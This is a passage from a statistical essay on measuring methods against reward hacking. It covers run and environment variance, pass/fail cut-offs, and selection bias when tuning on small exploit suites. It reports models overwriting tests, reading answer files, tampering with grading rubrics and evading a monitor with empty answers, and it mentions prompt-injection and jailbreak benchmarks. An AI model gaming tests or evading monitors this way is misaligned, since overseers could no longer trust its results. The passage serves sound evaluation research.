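σ²(run)/R + σ²(env)/k + σ²(run × env)/(Rk) + σ²(resp)/(Rkm)

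Each σ² is the variance of one effect, and its denominator is the number of independent draws of that effect in the average.

| Source of variation | More runs | More environments | More responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | reduce it | no effect | no effect |
| Environments | no effect | reduce it | no effect |
| Run × environment | reduce it | reduce it | no effect |
| Responses | reduce it | reduce it | reduce it |

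The run × environment interaction term covers cases where different runs find different exploits. One run might overwrite tests but never open answer files, while another does the reverse. These two runs could have the same suite average, but a third might find both exploits or neither.

With a single run, the last three terms add up to the variance from the previous section, including its design effect. The run term is new, and estimating it requires at least two runs.

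An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much this matters. It uses the team's five environments, with 200 prompts each and an average hacking rate of 50%. The variances are 0.05 for runs, 0.06 for environments, 0.04 for the interaction and 0.10 for responses, which keeps ρ at 0.5 within each run. The variance for runs is realistic, since if a third of runs reach a 45% hacking rate and the rest stay at zero, the variance between runs is 0.045.

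| Runs | Environments | Prompts per environment | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 200 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2,000 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 23.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 200 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 200 | 13.3 |
| unlimited | 5 | 200 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 9.1 |

Using ten times as many prompts makes no visible difference to the standard error. Going from one run to ten halves it, but adding more runs can't bring it below 11 points because every run uses the same five environments. With a single run, quadrupling the number of environments reduces the standard error surprisingly little.

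When the team compares two variants in the same environments, the environment term cancels, as it did for the DeepSeek models. But the run term counts twice, because each variant has its own runs. With one run per variant and the same numbers, the standard error of the difference is about 34 points, even if the two variants are equally good and respond to each environment in the same way. Training both variants with the same seeds reduces this error only if a seed that leads to hacking under one variant also tends to do so under the other.

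The formula depends on an estimate of σ²(run), which can be very bad when it comes from only a few runs. If a third of runs start hacking, a team that trains three will see no hacking about 30% of the time. It would then estimate the variance between runs as zero and conclude that its method is reliable.

### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

Researchers also use the word "seed" for the random choices a trained model makes when answering questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 20 such seeds each. One of their tests was AIME'24, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds.

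Sampling alone can't explain the top of that range, 15 points. The average of 30 independent right-or-wrong answers has a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points (0.5/√30), so the 15 may be the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The lower figures are plausible and large enough to change the ranking of similar models.

All of this variation belongs to the response term, because the models never changed. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging over at least ten evaluations, which is sensible for a small test. But evaluating one model ten times gives no information about what a second training run would produce. A paper that reports results "over ten seeds" could mean ten evaluations or ten training runs, so the kind of seed is worth checking.

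A small spread across evaluation seeds can also make a result look far too certain. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, ran one model on the same tests with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points. It warns against using this as a margin of error, because the test items stayed the same and the choice of items is the main source of uncertainty. The same applies to the choice of environments in an exploit suite.

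### When one run is enough

A developer that plans to release one particular model can reasonably ignore the run term. It needs to know how that model behaves, and it can test that model directly. It could even train several models and release one that didn't hack, but this only works for exploits it can detect.

A researcher who recommends a training method to others can't ignore the run term, but the team in the running example has only one run for each of its 20 variants.

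## What is lost when results are scored as yes or no

If the team in the running example sets its cut-off at a hacking rate of 20%, a variant that lowers the rate from 90% to 25% gets the same "no" as one that changes nothing.

### Responses, runs and methods

Researchers can reduce results to yes or no at three levels: whether a response hacks, whether a training run counts as hacked, and whether a method passes. The definitions vary, even between groups that study the same LeetCode loophole.

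| Level | Source | What counts as a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Response hacks | Wong and colleagues | The code passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones |
| Response hacks | Deng and colleagues | The same, or the response contains harmful tests, whether or not its code works |
| Run has hacked | Wong and colleagues | Hacks outnumber correct responses, or correct responses fall below half the rate before training |
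| Run has hacked | Deng and colleagues | At least half of the responses hack |
| Method works | *Steering RL Training* | Its models do not hack significantly more than models trained without the loophole |

Deng and colleagues call a model's tests harmful if they accept a trivial placeholder, reject the correct reference solution, or check less than the real tests do. A model that solves the problem and adds a short test of its own has apparently hacked by the last criterion. Their rule for hard-coded answers is much stricter about what counts as a hack. A response that memorises the visible examples isn't counted if it passes even one hidden test, which can happen by luck.

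The rules for scoring runs can also give different results. If 30% of a run's responses hack, 20% are correct and the rest fail, the run counts as having hacked under the first rule in the table but not under the second.

A yes can also cover two different behaviours. In some of the runs that Wong and colleagues count as hacked, the model stopped attempting the problems and never exploited the tests on a large scale. It usually stopped because the monitor didn't flag its empty or trivial answers. Such runs made up only 12 of the 670, but 40% of those with one especially heavy penalty.

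The rule for methods has a different weakness. It counts a method as working if a test finds no significant increase in hacking, so a method can pass more easily in a small, noisy experiment than in a large one, because a test with less data is less likely to detect an increase.

### Cut-offs as one more thing to tune

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a cut-off can matter. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a language-model judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a fixed three-part format. They recorded the score with and without the bonus to see when the model began to exploit it.

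They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both reached their thresholds. They tried three thresholds for the bonus (0.08 to 0.12) and four for the share (15% to 30%), which gave 12 onsets for each run.

In the six runs where the model hacked, the choice of thresholds moved the onset of hacking by between 4 and 142 steps. The shift was largest for the three-part format, where onset ranged from step 301 to step 443. The model produced this format only 66% of the time even when the researchers asked for it directly, so its use spread gradually. If training had stopped at step 350, a researcher could have reported the run as either hacked or clean, depending on the thresholds.

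But the ranges for the six runs don't overlap, so the runs started hacking in the same order under every pair of thresholds. Wang and colleagues publish the full range next to the most common onset, which lets readers check this.

A cut-off can also change how large an effect looks. Thaman gave the 13 models harder versions of the same tasks, with more honest work to do but the same exploits available. All 13 hacked more often, by 1.2 to 8.4 percentage points. Here is how many models would have "passed" under three possible cut-offs:

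| Hacking rate must be below | Models passing, standard tasks | Models passing, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0 |
| 5% | 8 | 6 |
| 10% | 11 | 8 |

With a cut-off of 1%, every model that had passed fails on harder tasks, but with a cut-off of 5%, only two do. A researcher who sees the rates before choosing the cut-off could support either conclusion.

The team in the running example can likewise tune its cut-off along with its penalty and monitor, but changing the cut-off can raise a variant's score without changing the model.

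### Easy and hard training problems

An experiment by Wong and colleagues shows how much information yes-or-no scoring can discard. They trained models on sets of 992 coding problems that differed in difficulty. Before training, the model's success rate was 20% on the hard set and 49% on the easy set. Without a monitor, the model hacked in all ten runs on the hard set and in six of ten on the easy set.

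That difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though it looks big. Fisher's exact test holds the totals fixed at 16 hacked runs and 4 clean runs, and calculates how often chance alone would divide them this unevenly between the two sets. Of the 4,845 ways to choose which 4 of the 20 runs are clean, 210 put all four on the easy set, which is a probability of 4.3%. The opposite split is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.09. If one more run on the easy set had stayed clean, the p-value would have been about 0.03.

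The researchers also recorded when hacking began, which was 70 steps later on average with the easy set (p < 0.001). A yes-or-no score leaves out this timing, since runs that start hacking at step 60 and step 390 both count as a yes. It also leaves out how much damage the hacking did. Among runs that hacked, models trained on the easy set still solved about 4 percentage points more test problems afterwards (p = 0.03).

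The contrast between the two p-values is probably somewhat exaggerated. Wong and colleagues don't specify whether the timing test also includes runs with monitors. If it does, the extra runs would account for some of its strength. The two tests also measure different things. A delay of 70 steps matters much more to a developer who stops training early than to one who trains for long enough that the model hacks anyway.

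The definition of a hacked run may have contributed to both results, because hacks must outnumber correct responses and a model gives more correct responses on easy problems. If the model kept solving problems at its starting rate, hacks would have to exceed 20% of responses on the hard set but 49% on the easy set. Some of the delay could come from this higher threshold. Comparing hacking rates on the test problems, which were the same for both sets, avoids the difference in thresholds.

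### Coarse steps and lucky passes

With five environments scored pass or fail, the suite score can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. If the cut-off is again a hacking rate of 20%, a variant that halves hacking from 80% to 40% in all five environments does not change the score. Lowering the rate from 21% to 19% in just one environment adds 20 points, even though a difference that small could easily be noise.

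A short list of pass-or-fail results is also easy to pass by luck. Each variant in the running example has a 50% chance of appearing fixed in each environment, so its chance of passing all five is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. With ten environments it would be 1 in 1,024, and with twenty about 1 in a million. Luck lasts longer for variants that work on most exploits but not all:

| Chance of passing one environment | All 5 | All 10 | All 20 |
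|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

A single method variant that fails on one exploit type in five would get a perfect score on a five-environment suite about a third of the time, and the team is testing 20 variants.

The table assumes that results in different environments are independent, which is optimistic when they all come from one training run. Four of the ten runs on the easy set didn't hack even without an anti-hacking method. If a run that never discovers hacking in training also doesn't hack in other environments, a useless method tested with a single training run would pass about 40% of the time, and adding environments wouldn't lower that rate.

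### The case for yes-or-no scores

Scoring results as yes or no sometimes loses very little information. Most runs in *Steering RL Training* ended either clean or with hacking rates of 40% to 60%, so any cut-off between about 5% and 35% would have sorted them nearly the same way. Khalifa and colleagues found an even sharper split when they added a line encouraging the exploit to the training prompts, then removed it for testing. Two models hacked nearly 100% of the time with the line and almost never without it.

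Scoring results as yes or no loses more information when the results are spread evenly around the cut-off, and almost none when they form two distant clusters. If a measure follows a normal distribution and a researcher splits it at the median, detecting a small difference takes about 1.6 times as many runs as with the original numbers.

Another argument for yes-or-no scoring is that it makes graders more reliable. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google study that replaced ratings on a multi-point scale with narrow yes-or-no questions. Raters agreed more, and took about half as long once the researchers had filtered out irrelevant questions. The new scores also made it easier to detect when the researchers had withheld important health data from the model.

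But those scores were averages of many yes-or-no answers, so they were graded scores. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, does the same on a larger scale, with 48,562 yes-or-no criteria according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). This is good evidence for asking graders narrow questions, but it doesn't support reducing all the answers to a single verdict on a method.

Some of the higher agreement also comes simply from having fewer options. Five researchers on Wang and colleagues' team independently graded 120 responses as showing no exploit, an emerging one or a dominant one. All five agreed on 85 responses, and their grades differed by only one level on 34 of the other 35. Merging "emerging" with "dominant" would raise the number of unanimous responses to 103, and merging it with "none" would raise it to 101, but neither change would make anyone's judgment more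 accurate.

Coarser scales do not always produce more agreement. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numerical scales and found that people and language models agreed most on the 0-to-5 scale. Agreement was weak on every scale for questions that are hard to judge from a single response, so agreement may depend more on the question than on the number of options.

For exploits that software or a clear rule can identify, yes-or-no labels seem reliable enough. In Wong and colleagues' medical environment, a judge that answered only yes or no matched human labels on 48 of 50 responses. Thaman checked 50 runs that the benchmark's rules had flagged as exploits and disagreed with the label on three. In all three, the model had listed a directory's contents but never used what it found there.

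Coarse results also have the advantage of revealing less about the suite. A team that sees only "pass" or "fail" has less to tune its method to than one that sees five hacking rates.

### When to use a rate, a time or a grade

A hacking rate is the better measure when some hacking occurs before training or when it grows gradually. In the medical environment, the model earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, and it sometimes agrees before any training. A yes-or-no score would therefore count practically every run as hacking. Wong and colleagues compared rates instead, and found that their improved probe monitor lowered the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor. Measuring rates usually takes no extra work, since a team needs them anyway to decide whether an environment falls below its cut-off.

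The time until hacking begins is more useful when most runs eventually hack and the developer can choose when to stop. Deng and colleagues assign the last step of training to runs that never hack, which makes the average onset depend on how long training lasts. With four clean runs out of ten, extending training from 400 to 800 steps would raise the average by 160 steps even if no run behaved differently. Deng and colleagues use the median, which avoids this problem as long as more than half of the runs hack. They also report the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking, a more cautious guide to when to stop. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, handles clean runs more directly by recording only that they had not hacked by the last step.

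A graded score makes sense when some hacks are much worse than others. The judge in *Terminal Wrench* separates serious exploits from non-serious hacks. A yes-or-no label would either count the non-serious ones as full hacks or ignore them. A method that turns serious exploits into non-serious hacks would look useless under the first rule and completely successful under the second.

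## How each recheck of a small suite adds bias

Each of the team's 20 variants has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five environments by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%. The team therefore has a nearly even chance of publishing a method with a perfect held-out score, even though every variant would fix only half of new environments.

When no variant passes all five, the best one nearly always passes four. The best score averages about 0.89 over many repetitions of the whole experiment. The chosen variant's true value is 0.5, so the selection bias is about 0.39.

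### More variants and more environments

The bias is approximately the standard error of one variant's score multiplied by the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.87. With 100 environments, the standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so the bias is about 0.093. With 1,000 environments, the bias is about 0.030. With five, the approximation gives 0.42, slightly above the exact 0.39, because it ignores that a score can't exceed 1.

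The expected best score also depends on how many variants the team tries:

| Variants tried | 5 environments | 100 environments | 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The first few variants add most of the bias. On five environments, testing a second variant raises the expected best score by 12 points, while testing a twentieth raises it by only 0.4. Even if a team tries only five variants, its best score overstates the truth by 25 points on average.

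Selection bias shrinks when one variant really is much better than the rest. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) simulates this with 1,000 estimates, 999 of them pure noise. As the true value of the remaining one rises from one standard error to four, an analyst who reports the largest estimate picks it more consistently, and the bias falls.

A small suite makes it hard for a good variant to stand out. Suppose one of the 20 variants would fix 90% of environments and the other 19 would fix 50%. With 100 environments, the gap is eight standard errors, and the good variant almost always scores highest. With five, the gap is 1.8 standard errors, and a team that breaks ties at random will pick the good variant only about half the time.

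### How much one score can reveal

A team that adjusts its method after each score has no fixed list of variants to count. Russo and Zou cover this case by measuring the mutual information between the final choice and the noise in the scores, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The mutual information is zero if the team chooses its method without looking at the suite. If the choice depends on the suite only through feedback that can take M different values, the mutual information is at most ln M nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

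They prove that the bias is at most σ√(2I), where I is the information in nats and σ limits how noisy each score is. For an average of k independent results between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/(2√k), which gives

bias ≤ √(I/2k)

Picking the best of 20 variants uses at most ln 20 (about 3.0) nats of information. The bound on the bias is then 0.55 for five environments and 0.12 for 100. The actual biases are 0.39 and 0.09.

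Suppose the team sees one score and uses it to decide what to try next. On five environments the score has six possible values, so it carries at most ln 6 = 1.79 nats (2.6 bits) of information. On 500 environments it has 501 possible values and carries up to 6.22 nats (9.0 bits). The bound on the bias is √(1.79/10) = 0.42 for the small suite but only √(6.22/1,000) = 0.08 for the large one, even though the large suite's score can carry over three times as much information.

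The bias is smaller on the large suite because it depends on how much information a score contains per environment. The information in a score grows only logarithmically with the number of environments, and the bound divides it by that number. A score contains at most 0.52 bits per environment on the small suite and 0.018 on the large one. A score of five out of five determines the result in every environment, and a score of four out of five leaves only five possibilities for which one failed. A score of 250 out of 500 gives almost no information about any particular environment.

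These figures are upper bounds, and the actual bias can be much smaller or zero. Russo and Zou give the example of an analyst who uses one result to decide which of many unrelated estimates to report. The choice depends entirely on the data, but the reported estimate is unbiased because it is independent of the result used to choose it. Similarly, a team that abandons a failed method for an unrelated one gets an unbiased score for the new method, provided it would have reported that score whatever it was. The score becomes biased when the new method keeps the parts of the old one that happened to work well on the suite.

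Each score on five environments can add up to 1.79 nats of information, so after two scores the bound on the bias is 0.60. A score can't overstate a true value of 0.5 by more than 0.5, so the bound no longer rules anything out. On 500 environments, this doesn't happen until the 41st score.

The bound also depends on how detailed the feedback is. If the team learned only whether a variant had passed all five environments, the bound would stay below 0.5 for three checks. If it saw which environments the variant had passed, a single check could reveal 5 × ln 2 = 3.47 nats, and the bound would already be 0.59. The AI agents that Chen's team used as researchers received this more detailed feedback.

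### Luck of the run and fit to the environments

A variant's score can be too high because its training run was lucky, for example if the model happened not to find an exploit. The method may also happen to suit the particular environments in the suite. Retraining the chosen variant with a new seed removes the luck of the run but not the fit to the environments, which only new environments will expose.

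In the running example, either error could produce the team's 100 yes-or-no results. Suppose every pass was the luck of a training run. If the team retrains its winning variant, the score drops to 0.5 on average, even on the same five environments. Suppose instead that each variant reliably fixes a different half of all exploit types, and the winner's half happens to include most of these five. Retraining then gives the same high score every time, and the score drops to 0.5 only on new environments.

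Retraining the winner is still worthwhile, since large differences between runs make lucky scores common. If a useless variant passes 40% of the time, as the previous section estimated from Wong and colleagues' easy problems, a team that tests 20 of them with one run each should expect about eight perfect scores. If the team requires three clean runs per variant, each useless variant would pass with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, which still leaves a 73% chance that at least one of the 20 passes.

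Extra runs also have a less obvious effect, which the invented variances from the section on training runs can illustrate. With one run per variant, those figures give the luck of the run a variance of about 0.058 in a five-environment average. Suppose variants also differ in how well they suit each environment, with a variance of 0.05, which averages out to 0.01 over five environments. If both errors are roughly normal, the selection bias divides between them in proportion to their variances. For the best of 20 equally good variants, measured in percentage points of hacking rate, the bias is roughly:

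| Runs per variant | Bias from luck of the run | Bias from fit to the environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 7 |
| 3 | 21 | 11 |
| 10 | 9 | 15 |
| unlimited | 0 | 19 |

More runs per variant reduce the total bias but increase the part that comes from fit to the five environments. With one run each, the winner is mostly the variant with the luckiest run. With ten, the team can detect which variant does best on these environments, so it selects more strongly for fit. The exact figures are crude because a hacking rate can't fall below zero, but the direction of these changes doesn't depend on them. A team that adds runs therefore also needs more environments.

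Tuning can also fit a method to chance results. If a researcher adds a penalty because one unlucky run opened an answer file, the penalty stays in the method even when later seeds don't repeat the behavior.

Yes-or-no scoring can make both errors larger. Suppose a variant's true hacking rate is 20% in every environment, exactly the cut-off for counting an exploit as fixed, and its measured rate has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, independently in each environment. The average over five environments then has a standard error of 4.5 points, and the best of 20 such variants would appear to hack about 12% of the time instead of 20%. If the team instead scores each environment as fixed or not, each has a 50% chance of being scored as fixed. The best variant would then appear to fix 89% of exploits on average, when the true figure is 50%.

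With fit, too, a small improvement can cross the cut-off. If tuning lowers the hacking rate from 25% to 19% in all five environments but has no effect elsewhere, the suite score rises from 0 to 1, while the hacking rate in a new environment would still be 25%.

### Why tuning is worse than choosing from a list

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score well on a fixed benchmark. Picking the best of several candidates, or testing over many rounds, would produce some false gains even if every round used fresh test data. Standard corrections account for both by counting the tests. Reusing the same data creates a further problem, because later candidates depend on earlier results.

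Counting the tests is no longer enough if the team designs each variant after learning whether the previous one passed. The second variant could be either of two, depending on the first result, the third could be any of four, and so on. The team still tests only 20 variants, but it could have tested any of 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million. Which ones it tests depends on the quirks of the suite, so a correction has to cover all of them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* describes this effect in bits of feedback, where b bits can multiply the chance of a misleading result by up to 2^b.

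Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a formula that turns this count into a margin of error. If the feedback could lead to any of M variants, then with probability 1 − δ all of their scores on k environments are within √(ln(2M/δ)/2k) of the truth. For 1,000 environments and 95% confidence, the margins are:

| How the team chooses its 20 variants | Variants it could have tested | Margin (points) |
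|---|---|---|
| From a list written in advance | 20 | 5.8 |
| After seeing each pass or fail | about 1 million | 9.4 |
| After seeing each exact score | about 10⁵⁷ | 26 |

With five environments, the formula gives a margin of 61 points even for a single variant chosen in advance, so the margin is already too wide to be useful before tuning starts.

These margins cover the worst case. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how bad the worst case can be with an attack on machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predicted labels and see how accurate they are on a hidden test set. The attack needs no knowledge of the problem:

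1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take a majority vote of the lists kept.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance. The vote adds up these small agreements, while the errors partly cancel. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the best single list would score about 53%, but the vote would score about 61%. On fresh items, both would be right half the time. With N submissions, the bias from the vote grows like √N, compared with √(log N) for picking the best list.

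Ordinary tuning can do something similar to this attack on an exploit suite, even though a researcher can't choose a model's results in each environment and take a vote. A researcher might test 20 small adjustments one at a time, keep the ones that seem to help, reverse the ones that seem to hurt, and combine them all. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* includes a simple model of this procedure, in which every adjustment is useless and their effects add up. The expected bias of the combination is √(2d/π) standard errors for d adjustments. This is 3.6 standard errors for 20 adjustments and 8.0 for 100, compared with 1.9 and 2.5 for picking the best single one.

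The combination uses only one round of adaptation, since the team tests all the adjustments before any result influences the method. One round is still enough to change how much test data the team needs. The amount needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of checks when the list is fixed in advance, but can grow in direct proportion to that number when the checks are adaptive and the team uses ordinary averages.

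The same effect appears in a simulation from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, where the data have 10,000 variables with no relation to the labels. An analyst keeps variables that correlate with the label in both the training set and the holdout set, then combines 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier is over 63% accurate on the 10,000 holdout examples but only 50% accurate on new data. The analyst's only unusual step was using the holdout set to choose the variables as well as to test the classifier.

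Adaptive tuning adds little to the score on a suite of five environments, because choosing the best of 20 unrelated variants already gives an expected score of 0.89, leaving at most 0.11 to gain. Tuning makes more difference on suites of hundreds of environments, where simple selection adds little bias. On a small suite, the main danger of tuning is that it makes a lucky result reproducible, because a method adjusted to pass five environments will probably pass them again after retraining.

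### When choosing by validation is safe

Validating on a test differs in kind from training on it, according to the Alignment Forum post from the first section. In the post's example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains directly against the test, and a misaligned model can learn to pass with a small change, passing is no evidence of alignment and the chance that the model is aligned stays at 10%. If the developer instead uses the test only at the end, they discard any model that fails and try another idea. Aligned models that pass (0.1 × 0.9) are as common as misaligned ones that pass (0.9 × 0.1), so the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned.

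This argument is correct, and the number of ideas tried doesn't affect the answer, because trying ten times as many ideas produces ten times as many true passes as well as false ones. The argument holds only if the ideas are independent, the developer fixes the pass rule in advance, and earlier failures don't influence later ideas.

This is also consistent with the 47% calculated above. In the running example, no variant is better than any other, so a perfect score can't identify a good one. The selection bias is how far the winning score overstates the variant's true performance. The post's calculation gives the probability that a winner is sound, which depends on how many sound ideas there were to begin with.

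For an exploit suite, the odds also depend heavily on the number of environments. Call a variant sound if it would pass 95% of environments, and suppose that 10% of the team's ideas are sound. If unsound variants pass 50% of environments, each additional pass multiplies the odds that a variant is sound by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If they pass 80%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.19. The chance that a variant is sound, given that it passed every environment, is then:

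| Environments passed | Unsound variants pass 50% | Unsound variants pass 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 12% |
| 5 | 73% | 21% |
| 10 | 99% | 38% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

A suite of five can separate sound methods from poor ones fairly well, but not from methods that work on most exploits. A larger suite can make that distinction, but only 36% of sound variants would pass every environment in a suite of 20. With a larger suite, a team would therefore do better to allow a few failures, as long as it decides how many in advance.

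A team doesn't know what share of its ideas are sound, and the ideas are not independent. As a commenter on the post pointed out, most alignment ideas may work, or hardly any may. The number of attempts then matters after all, because it is evidence about the share. Twenty useless variants, each with a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect score, would produce 0.6 perfect scores on average, so one perfect score in 20 attempts is little reason to think any of the ideas work. A perfect score on the first attempt is stronger evidence, but a reader can't tell the two cases apart unless the team reports how many variants it tried.

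The argument fails completely when the team repairs variants instead of discarding them. Suppose an unsound variant passes three environments and fails two, and a researcher adds a specific fix for each failure. The variant now passes all five, but the two new passes are not evidence that it is sound, because almost any variant would pass those environments with the same fixes. With only three informative passes, the chance that the variant is sound falls from 73% to 43%. After five such repairs, it would be back at 10%, the same as if the developer had trained against the test.

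Even 43% is too high, because it ignores the two original failures. A sound variant fails a given environment only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for an unsound one. If we count both failures as evidence, the chance that the variant was sound before the repairs drops below 1%.

A repair may also prevent exploits that the suite doesn't contain. A penalty for opening any file outside the task folder could prevent many of them, while a penalty for opening one particular filename would prevent almost none. The method would pass the repaired environment with either penalty, so the team needs environments that haven't influenced the method to tell which penalty works more broadly. A few repairs can use up all the environments in a suite of five, but the same repairs would leave more than 90 unused in a suite of 100.

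## What experiments show about tuning against few benchmarks

The study that Chen and colleagues published through Anthropic in August 2026, in which AI agents replaced human researchers, is close to a full-scale trial of the tune-and-recheck loop. They assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten kinds of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. For each kind, the agents tuned their methods on three to five benchmarks, which averaged about 200 test examples. The hidden benchmark and the final audit then measured how far the gains carried over.

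A method's score on one benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model starts at 50% and training raises it to 80%, the method has closed 60% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if the model's result fails to improve on even one benchmark.

| Failure | Methods proposed | Gap closed by the winner | What the hidden benchmark changed |
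|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | text-adventure games |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | a new incentive to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | an agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | a new family of attacks |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | new occupations and format |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | a different regulation |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | new games |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | checking summaries |
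| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | science questions |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | pushback over several turns |

### The reward-hacking suite

For reward hacking, the agents trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small open-weight model. Most of the suite consists of questions from the 2024 study that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on hackable datasets. These questions cover two themes, "revealed reward" and "world-affecting reward", in multiple-choice and free-form versions. A test from another 2024 paper checks whether the model tampers with the rubric used to grade it.

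The winning method closed 96% of the gap after the agents had proposed only 44 methods, far fewer than for any other failure. So little of the gap remained that the suite could hardly have ranked more methods.

The hidden benchmark was MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-adventure games in which a player can often earn more reward by acting unethically. The method that ranked first on the benchmarks used for tuning also beat the untrained model on MACHIAVELLI. Chen and colleagues plot this gain but don't give its value.

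This is good evidence that the method did more than teach the model to answer the tuned questions. It is weaker evidence about the exploits discussed so far, because a MACHIAVELLI game that rewards betrayal has no scoring flaw and so isn't an exploit environment in the sense used here. The agents also worked on a released model, not one that was learning to hack under reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains in their study would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

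### Ten gains out of ten

For all ten failures, the method ranked first on the tuned benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If training were equally likely to raise or lower a hidden score, all ten would rise about once in 1,000 tries (1/2¹⁰). The ten results aren't fully independent, since the power-seeking and reward-hacking tests both use MACHIAVELLI, but luck is still a poor explanation. Selection on the hidden benchmark can't explain the results either, because the ranking used only the tuned benchmarks.

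The audit supports the same conclusion. It uses Petri, a tool that has one language model invent new scenarios and talk to the model being tested, after which a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters.

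Tuning on a handful of benchmarks can produce real improvements, but a comparison with the untrained model doesn't show how much of each tuned gain carried over to the hidden benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on the tuned benchmarks and 5% on the hidden one would still count as a success by that comparison.

The hidden benchmarks were also easier to generalize to than a new exploit type would be. Chen and colleagues required each one to test the same mechanism as the tuned benchmarks, on different material. They note that a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies when instructed to, and they chose not to test transfer between such cases. For exploit suites, the ten results therefore correspond to testing a familiar exploit type in new environments.

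### Tuning on a single benchmark

To find out whether using several benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one group of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that a model processes. They then retrained the winning method from its source code and tested it more widely:

| Benchmark | Role | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | tuned | 70.9% |
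| Tensor Trust, extraction | unseen | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | unseen | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | unseen | 69.4% |

Retraining makes it unlikely that the 70.9% came from a lucky run. The method reliably improves results on the tuned benchmark but doesn't help on either Tensor Trust test, which makes this a fairly pure case of overfitting to a benchmark.

The InjecAgent result complicates this, because the method worked about as well there as on the benchmark it was tuned for. Chen and colleagues plot this result but discuss only the two failures, and they conclude that the method is specific to one benchmark's surface. A researcher who had held out only InjecAgent would have reported nearly complete generalization, while one who had held out only Tensor Trust would have reported none. Treating the three unseen benchmarks as a sample gives an average of 20% and a 95% interval from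 about −88% to 128%, which is too wide to show how the method would do on a fourth.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Each of three groups of eight agents tuned on a different benchmark, and together the groups trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When they tested each group's winner on three scores it had not been tuned on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

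These tuned gains are unlikely to be luck either, because they are medians over eight agents that each searched for a method. Most of the improvement must have been specific to the benchmark.

However, only two of the three unseen scores measure resistance to jailbreaks, as Chen and colleagues explain in the web version of the study. The third is the share of harmless requests that the model still answers, so a method could resist more jailbreaks, refuse more harmless requests and show no change in its average. But each winner rose on one score and fell on two, so it must have got worse on at least one of the two unseen jailbreak scores.

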